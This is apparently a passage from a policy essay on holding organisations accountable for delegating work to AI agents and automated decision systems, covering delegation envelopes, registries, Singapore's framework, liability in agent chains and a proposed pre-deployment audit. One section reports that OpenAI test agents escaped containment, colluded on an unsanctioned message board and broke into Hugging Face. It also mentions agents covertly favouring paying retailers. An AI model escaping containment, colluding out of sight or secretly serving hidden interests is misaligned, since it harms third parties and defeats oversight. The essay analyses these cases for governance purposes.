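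Permissions are a better guide to how much damage an agent could do, and they are easier to record and withdraw. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes regulating the permission that an account holder gives an agent. The holder must be able to revoke it, and it can't cover anything the holder isn't allowed to do. The paper uses an economic model to compare giving the platform the final say over such agents, giving it to the user, and requiring platforms to admit any agent that meets certified standards. Platforms may block useful agents to protect their own business, while users and agent developers don't bear all the harm that agents cause to others. Certification can reduce both problems in the model, though the simulations are illustrative and don't measure any real platform.

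However, people can use an agent for very different purposes under the same permission. A housing officer who lets an agent read claimants' files could ask it to find a missing document, or to rank claimants by how likely they are to be lying. The second request uses the agent to judge whom to suspect, and her managers may never know she made it.

A policy can separate the two. The agency might let staff use agents to search files but not to rank claimants, and senior managers could defend that policy to a forum before anyone used an agent. They could not blame the officer for a request the policy allowed. If she broke the policy, she would have to answer for that, and so would the managers if nobody had enforced it. A forum should therefore start with the policy, then use records of permissions and a sample of tasks to check whether staff follow it. Consumers have no such policy, so more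 depends on the default permissions developers choose for them.

### Drawing the limits in advance

Software can apply some of these limits automatically. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking anyone. An action *a* is inside the envelope *D* if it passes four tests:

*D* = {*a* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}

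The symbol ∧ means "and", so the agent can take an action alone only if the action fits what the user asked for (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and has the organisation's authority (ι).

In one example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent must check the current travel policy before it searches for flights that arrive in time, and it must use airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is below a cap. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a notification. It must ask about an increase close to the cap, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip. If the agent relied on an outdated travel policy, it might find an excellent flight but have no authority to book it.

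An agent often can't be sure whether an action passes all four tests, because it has to interpret ordinary language. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting it act only when the probability of passing reaches a threshold, which rises with the stakes. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month could still take an average of up to 50 outside the envelope, even if its estimates were accurate.

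Limits on single actions can also fail to control their combined effect. If the company let the agent buy tickets that cost up to $200 extra, 1,000 rebookings could add $200,000 to its travel bill. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a test for whole sequences of actions. It covers cumulative risk and rules such as one that stops the same person from both drafting and approving a payment.

The envelope is a conceptual framework, and Armesto and Kolb propose measures for testing it but report no results. They also acknowledge that an authorised action isn't necessarily a good one. If the envelope permitted an agent to rank claimants by suspicion, the agent could do so without exceeding its limits, and the agency would still have to defend where it set them.

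### A registry of delegations

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a system for teams that share their work with AI. The team keeps a registry of what it has delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, why the team chose that level and how well the AI has performed. A named person is accountable for every output. The team must also be able to give the work back to people easily and without stigma.

The right level of autonomy depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the result, how much harm a mistake could do and how well the AI has done that task before. Bara has four levels, from helping a person to working independently within set limits, and the team can also exclude AI from a task. Increasing autonomy is much harder than reducing it. To move from the third level to the fourth, an AI system must complete at least eight rounds of work at the third level with no critical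 errors. It moves down immediately after a critical error, and any member of the team can demote it without formal approval.

This gives a forum a reason for each delegation and a way to reverse it, which many agencies that automated welfare decisions couldn't offer. But the registry contains only what people enter. Bara illustrates the system with an invented software team in which one developer adds an AI-generated configuration file to the product without review. The file is correct, but the delegation isn't in the registry. Real teams with deadlines would probably do this often, and Bara concedes that some will ignore the rules under pressure.

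The registry also suits separate tasks better than continuous work. If a consultant develops a strategy over 40 exchanges with an AI system, there may be no single moment when she delegated anything. Bara suggests that she pause every 25 to 30 minutes and explain her decisions in her own words, without the AI's help. These pauses might show that the AI has taken over the analysis, but Bara leaves field studies of the whole system to future work.

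### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched guidance on 22 January 2026 for organisations that use agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

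IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official text from Singapore's technology and media authority, reached version 1.5 in May. It sets out four things for organisations to do:

1. **Assess and limit the risks.** The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent, then restricts the agent's tools and access.
2. **Make people meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibilities among its own staff and its vendors, and chooses which steps need human approval.
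3. **Add technical controls.** It tests agents before launch, introduces them gradually and monitors them afterwards.
4. **Help users act responsibly.** It tells them what the agent can do and trains them to supervise it without losing their own skills.

The first step concerns the choice to delegate. IMDA wants organisations to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks, and notes that software following fixed steps may suit some tasks better. IMDA's factors include whether the agent can change records or only read them, whether someone could undo its actions, and how much an outside vendor lets the organisation see.

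IMDA accepts that people can't continuously supervise large numbers of agents. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. This monitoring can reveal reviewers who approve every request within seconds, probably without reading it.

One of the framework's company examples is Dayos, an automation firm that sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

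Dayos, which sells the platform its agent runs on, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates from before or after the change. The envelope and the registry still lack evidence that an organisation can put them into practice. The Dayos example provides good evidence of this for such limits, but it can't show that the limits prevented mistakes. The framework is also voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to defend their choices to an outside body.

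### When agents delegate to other agents

Bara leaves out chains of agents because spreading accountability along a chain could leave no person answerable. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) try to make such chains accountable. In their definition, delegation allocates a task, transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and requires clear roles and limits, a clear purpose and some basis for trust.

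Suppose a user asks agent A to organise a conference. A asks agent B to arrange the venue, and B asks agent C to negotiate the price. Under their proposal:

1. A divides the work until someone can check the result of each part.
2. A gives B only the permissions its part needs, and B gives C fewer still. C might see the venue budget but not the guests' addresses.
3. B checks C's work and sends A a signed record of the check along with its own results.
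4. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B seeks compensation from C.

A signed record identifies who vouched for the work, but it doesn't prove that the work was good. Instructions can also change meaning as agents pass them on. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may carry out any request that doesn't break its safety rules, without considering whether the request still serves the user's purpose. If each handoff preserved the user's meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, five handoffs would preserve it only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

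Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At set points in a chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. Since an AI agent can't bear liability, a company would have to accept it on the agent's behalf, presumably for a fee. Stopping to ask could bring back the constant approval requests that tire reviewers out, so Tomašev and colleagues would reserve interruptions for important or uncertain steps. They report no trial of the framework.

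Existing law mostly assumes a shorter chain. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the statute doesn't settle which company is responsible when one company's agent selects a second company's agent, which then calls on a third. The organisation that started the chain may not know which agents took part. She recommends logging every handoff, giving each agent a verifiable identity and making rules for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

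Srinivasan observes that no person chose the particular combination of agents. But someone let the first agent recruit others, and can answer for doing so. An organisation could forbid its agents from delegating further, or let them delegate only to agents it has already checked, just as a builder might need a client's permission to use subcontractors.

### What agency law offers

The law of agency governs people who act on others' behalf, such as lawyers, brokers and employees. Kolt uses it as a guide to AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly. A human agent must interpret the instructions of the principal (the person the agent works for) reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, act loyally, and tell the principal what she would want to know. An agent generally can't appoint a subagent without reason to believe that the principal consents, except in an emergency when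 the agent can't reach her. If AI agents followed the same rule, a user who hadn't mentioned subagents would normally not have authorised their use.

American agency law can also apply to the choice to delegate, because it can make principals liable for negligently selecting or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, which would overlap with negligent entrustment. The existing rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents that behave unpredictably. Removing the limit could make a careful small business pay for harm nobody could have foreseen. Courts could instead keep it and ask whether the general danger was foreseeable. Someone who gives wide permissions to an agent known to be erratic can expect harm, even without knowing what form it will take.

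Other parts of agency law fit software badly. Principals influence human agents through pay, penalties and supervision, but a commission doesn't motivate an AI agent. Its failures often come from a lack of ability rather than disloyalty, and it may act too fast for anyone to supervise closely. Kolt also cites a warning that tying liability to control could reward companies for controlling their agents less. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

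The developer's influence is another difficulty. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) applies the title's term to developers that keep shaping an agent's actions, often out of sight, while it supposedly works for the user. A shopping agent, for example, might quietly favour retailers that pay its developer. The user can't answer for a preference she had no way of discovering, though she can answer for giving the agent her credit card. Lee argues that current agency law can't deal adequately with such developers, and wants to adapt it rather than abandon it.

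### Bad conduct or a bad choice?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered wrong advice from an airline's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

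The chatbot only answered questions, so it was much simpler than today's agents, but anyone whose agent causes harm would be tempted to use Air Canada's defence. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The judgment was about bad information, and the airline could have been liable in the same way for a clerk's wrong answer. Moffatt could win without anyone asking why Air Canada used a chatbot for these questions instead of sending passengers to the policy itself.

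California's suit against OpenAI comes closer to addressing the choice to delegate. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

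DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to saying that the model "went rogue" in the incident, because this distracts from the decisions people made. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that better-behaved models and lawsuits are useful but neither replaces advance control over what an agent can do. He wants agents that propose consequential actions to have a separate approver and auditor.

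The agents' conduct still matters. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI hadn't chosen this behaviour, but any company that now runs a similar test will find it hard to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

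California can argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate without treating the agents as wrongdoers or proving that the test was a mistake, and AB 316 may stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI could argue that it had to make the agents less likely to refuse to learn what they could do, and that leaving their abilities untested would also put the public at risk. That is a good reason to run some test, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it needed this one, who approved it, and whether fewer agents on machines with no route to the internet could have answered the same question. Hugging Face had not agreed to take the risk. But a court could decide the case on the quality of the containment alone, without asking OpenAI to justify running the test.

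## How could a justification be audited before deployment?

Courts mostly examine an organisation's reasons for using a system after someone has been harmed. An auditor could examine them earlier, while the organisation can still change its decision. No law discussed so far requires a complete audit of the choice to delegate, but researchers and governments have proposed or tried most of its parts. The table shows the eight steps of an audit of the invented benefits agency, which wants software to decide its 100,000 claims a year.

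| Step | What the agency does | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | States in writing what the system will improve, and compared with what | No result could prove the claim false, or the agency changes it after seeing results |
| 2. Weigh alternatives | Prices and tries out a clearer form, more staff, and automating approvals only | It priced only the software, or a cheaper option does as well |
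| 3. Test on local data | Runs the system on old claims that experts have decided afresh | The system falls short of the claim, overall or for a group such as disabled claimants |
| 4. Run a shadow trial | Runs the system on new claims while caseworkers decide them | It makes more mistakes than the caseworkers, or can't handle incomplete claims |
| 5. Run a limited trial | Lets the system decide a random share of claims, with real staff and real appeals | The results can't rule out that it leaves more people with a wrong decision |
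| 6. Publish | Releases the claim, the results and any dissent | Outsiders can't check the agency's conclusion |
| 7. Approve or refuse | Sends the case to someone outside the project | That person had no real power to refuse |
| 8. Set an expiry date | Names the day on which approval lapses | The agency has no workable way to go back to caseworkers |

The cheaper steps come first, and the agency can abandon the project after any of the first four, before the system has affected any claimants.

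### The claim and the alternatives

"Our software is 95% accurate" is hard to audit because it leaves out what counts as accurate and what would happen without the software. An agency might instead claim that, once appeals are over, its system will leave fewer eligible people without support than its caseworkers do. That claim includes an outcome and a comparison, and it could turn out to be false. The agency should give it to the auditor before anyone sees a result. Otherwise staff could try several measures and report whichever makes the software look best.

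The auditor then checks whether the agency considered the alternatives fairly. Liu and colleagues use the term "total cost of ownership" for everything an organisation spends on formulating, developing, evaluating and maintaining a system. They want organisations to ask whether spending that money another way would improve people's lives more.

### Testing a vendor's figures

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized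 patients.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to count. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Each figure could therefore be right by its own definition. A hospital that had already written down which patients it wanted the tool to identify, and how early, would have known which figure to ask for.

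The results also varied from one hospital to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and got an average AUC of 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported, but its model for patient deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly as Epic had claimed. A buyer therefore needs an outside test to find out which of a vendor's figures are sound.

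Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert cut-off at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. Even with a suitable cut-off, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

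The benefits agency can run a similar test by asking experts to decide a sample of old claims again. The experts shouldn't see the original decisions or the system's answers, because either could influence them. The sample should include enough claims from smaller groups to show whether the system is wrong more often for some groups than for others.

### What a shadow trial can show

Old files may be tidier than new claims, which arrive with payslips missing and questions unanswered. So a shadow trial tests the system on new claims as they come in, but nobody acts on its answers. Caseworkers decide the same claims as usual, and experts later check both sets of decisions.

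Keeping the system's answers from staff also prevents those answers from affecting the outcomes used to test it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test the old and new versions of a sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already depended on its alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which the researchers used to identify sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. An agency can avoid this problem by running its shadow trial before its staff start to rely on the system.

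A shadow trial can't show what happens after a refusal, because nobody receives the system's refusals and so nobody appeals against them. It also can't show whether caseworkers would follow the system's bad advice or ignore its good advice.

### How many claims are enough?

With the present application form, caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong and the system would get 5% wrong. To tell two such rates apart, the agency needs roughly this number of claims in each group:

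*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, so if the rates were the same, chance would produce a "significant" difference in 5% of trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so if the rates differ as much as expected, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

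| What the agency wants to compare | System | Staff | Claims needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions wrong at first | 5% | 8% | about 1,060 |
| Decisions still wrong after appeals | 4.0% | 3.2% | about 8,500 |

The second comparison needs eight times as many claims, mainly because the gap is 0.8 percentage points instead of 3, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. This comparison also matters more to claimants, and its result is the opposite of the first comparison's.

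A shadow trial can settle the first comparison with fewer claims than the table shows, because the system and the caseworkers decide the same claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 1,060 claims in total would be enough, instead of 1,060 for each.

Using too few claims for the second comparison would be wasteful and could also make the system look safer than it is. With 1,060 claims in each group, the agency would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference in surviving errors, so it would probably find "no significant difference" and might announce that the system was as safe as its staff. The auditor and the agency should therefore agree before the trial how much extra harm would be unacceptable, and the auditor should fail the system unless the trial rules out that much.

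### A limited trial with real appeals

To compare surviving errors, the agency has to let the system decide some real claims. It could take about two months' claims and randomly assign 8,500 to the system and 8,500 to caseworkers. Claimants in both groups could appeal as usual. Experts would then check the refusals that still stood, since every mistake in this example is a wrongful refusal.

The trial uses people who didn't volunteer for it, so the agency needs someone's permission before it starts, as well as approval at the end. The agency can reduce the harm by paying everyone the experts find eligible. If the earlier estimates are right, that would be about 340 people in the system's group and 272 in the caseworkers' group. Without the trial, those 272 might never have learned of the mistake. The agency should publish the caseworkers' error rate even if it rejects the software, because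 it would then have to explain what it was doing about those errors.

Supporters of automation can object that these steps delay the benefits. If the system with better appeals would leave 700 fewer people a year with a wrong decision, every six months of testing means about 350 more people are left with one. This justifies running the early steps quickly and improving appeals straight away. It doesn't justify skipping the trial, because the agency doesn't yet know whether the system would achieve that reduction. Going straight to launch would leave 800 more people a year with a wrong decision, based on the figures for the system as the vendor offers it.

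### Approval that can be refused and can run out

The agency should publish the audit results before anyone decides whether to approve the system, so that claimants' groups can point out what the auditor missed. The person who decides must also be realistically able to refuse. If the agency has already signed a five-year contract and dismissed its caseworkers, rejecting the system would leave nobody to process claims.

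The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance before each system goes live, and that the Secretariat publish a summary every year. Signing would give that official a reason to read the evidence, but the official usually runs the programme and wants the software.

Canadian departments must already review, approve and update their published impact assessments on a schedule. An expiry date gives more protection than a review date, because the agency has to stop using the system unless someone renews the approval, whereas a late review lets it keep running. A two-year approval might suit the benefits agency, with an earlier deadline if the law changes or claimants start winning many more appeals. The agency should begin the renewal audit months ahead and keep enough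 trained caseworkers to take over. Otherwise, the approver will renew a bad system to avoid stopping payments.

Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version of its sepsis model after the 2021 study and a series of news reports, as Wang and colleagues recount. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after the second came out. Some of them may have had good reason, since the first version's AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. An expiry date would have required each organisation to check whether the model worked well there.

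### Impact assessments in practice

Canada has required impact assessments long enough to show how departments respond. Early on, departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself, and the Department of National Defence had failed to complete one, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The total had reached five by the policy's third review and 18 by 2024, when researchers had identified hundreds of federal uses of AI. Many of those uses don't need an assessment because they don't directly affect people or businesses, a government spokesperson said in CTV News's *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

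These figures don't give a completion rate, because they don't show how many systems needed an assessment. Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, doesn't show this either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems on the register and found that departments use 86% of them internally. It also found that the entries describe technical capabilities but contain little about staff discretion, training or uncertainty. It warns that such a register can become a "performative compliance exercise" that lets people see a system without helping them challenge it.

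There is little evidence on how often assessments come late or lead departments to abandon a project. Bitar and colleagues didn't report how many of the first five assessments came out only after launch. Departments publish the final version shortly before launch, so if they abandon a project because of an assessment, there may be no public record of it. Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. The EU's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights hasn't started to apply, and few employers have published the audits that New York City requires. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after a pilot on real applications, not because of a written assessment.

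Even a complete assessment can miss what matters to the people it covers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared Canada's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and safeguards. Applicants still relied on one another to guess how officials made decisions, and described long, uncertain waits that the assessment barely covered. People who post about their visas are probably unhappier than most applicants, and they can't always tell whether software or an officer caused a delay. But the department could have learned about the waits by asking applicants before it finished the assessment.

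The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2021 that assessments are unlikely to change what companies build, because companies absorb the requirements into their existing routines, where lawyers and compliance staff turn open questions about social harm into manageable paperwork that protects the company. He still supports assessments because they leave records that regulators can use to learn how companies make these decisions and to write better rules. Canada's record fits his prediction, but the low numbers could also reflect the pandemic and a narrow policy. His argument is a reason to include trials in the audit, since staff can't produce a good trial result through better paperwork.

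### Who should do the audit?

Internal teams are well placed to run the tests because they know the agency's data and can start before the agency has chosen a vendor. But they work for the managers who want the software, so someone else should judge the results.

A paid outside auditor is formally more independent, but a firm that gives its clients failing audits may soon lose them. Canada requires outside experts to review systems above the lowest impact level, and a Government of Canada (2025) guide helps departments commission those reviews, so a department can choose its own reviewer. A national audit office could instead choose the auditor and charge the agency a fixed fee, so that the auditor's next job wouldn't depend on pleasing the agency.

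Regulators don't depend on the agency for business, and they can have the legal power to demand documents. But they tend to be understaffed and may lack technical skills, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests. A regulator could realistically recheck a sample of audits and examine the most dangerous systems itself.

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would go further and require licences. They propose treating high-risk AI systems as unlawful until developers show that they are accurate, fair, free of discrimination and manipulation, and legitimate in purpose. This would put the burden of proof on developers, who know their systems best, and stop a bad product before hundreds of agencies buy it. It would also delay good products and favour large developers that can afford the process.

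A product licence can't establish whether a particular agency should use the product. Regulators approve medicines for sale, but a doctor still has to decide whether a patient needs one. The benefits agency would still have to compare the software with its own caseworkers and justify automating refusals. A licensing body could help most by organising the 8,500-claim comparison once for many agencies.

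Auditors need a clear right to information about why an agency wanted a system, as well as access to the software. Loi and Spielkamp argue that a public body can answer to citizens indirectly, by opening its systems to auditors. But when they examined 16 sets of guidelines for governments, they found that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what their audits are for.

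### Secrecy, cost and systems that change

Vendors often refuse to reveal how their products work, and some have legitimate secrets to protect, but much of the audit doesn't require those secrets. For example, researchers tested Epic's proprietary model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. When an auditor does need the code, such as to find out why the system fails one group, she can sign a non-disclosure agreement. Bitar and colleagues recommended publishing at least a plain-language summary of such reviews. The agency should write these rights into the tender, while vendors are still competing for the contract, and reject any vendor that won't allow testing.

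A small town can't run the whole audit alone. A town that decides 2,000 claims a year would need more than eight years to collect the 17,000 needed for the limited trial. Coston and colleagues point out that even a comprehensive internal audit may be too slow and expensive for a small public-sector team. They suggest that organisations doing similar work could share a common set of questions, and the 27 that Wang and colleagues wrote would be a start. Towns could also pool their claims in one trial. Each would still need a local test, because the sepsis results varied so much between hospitals, but a few hundred old files would be enough to reveal a disastrous error rate.

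A system may also change after approval. Canada requires a new impact assessment after a significant modification, but not after a security patch or a straightforward move to another server. The Australian Government advises agencies to plan how they will review and acceptance-test a system when its use changes. Both policies are harder to apply to a language model that its vendor updates every few months, since a small update could change how the model processes a claim.

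The agency should therefore get approval for a particular version and have the vendor give notice of any update. It can run each new version on a fixed set of claims whose right answers it already knows. If the results barely change, the approval can stand until it expires, but if they change substantially, the agency should repeat the shadow trial. It should keep the test claims secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the system to pass.

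### Reasons written afterwards

An agency may write its justification to fit a choice it has already made, such as when officials look for reasons to use software that a minister has already announced. An auditor can check the dates for signs of this, such as a claim first written down after the vendor's demonstration, or savings that the agency promised to the finance ministry before it wrote the justification. Green also wants agencies to involve the public earlier, while they are deciding which uses of algorithms are worth exploring.

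If a fair trial shows that a system leaves fewer eligible people without support, claimants benefit even if the minister's motives were bad. A trial is also harder to manipulate than a statement of purpose, because officials don't know in advance which claimants will win their appeals. They could still hold the trial in an office with unusually simple claims, or end it as soon as the figures look good. The auditor should therefore choose the offices, fix the closing date in advance and receive the data directly.
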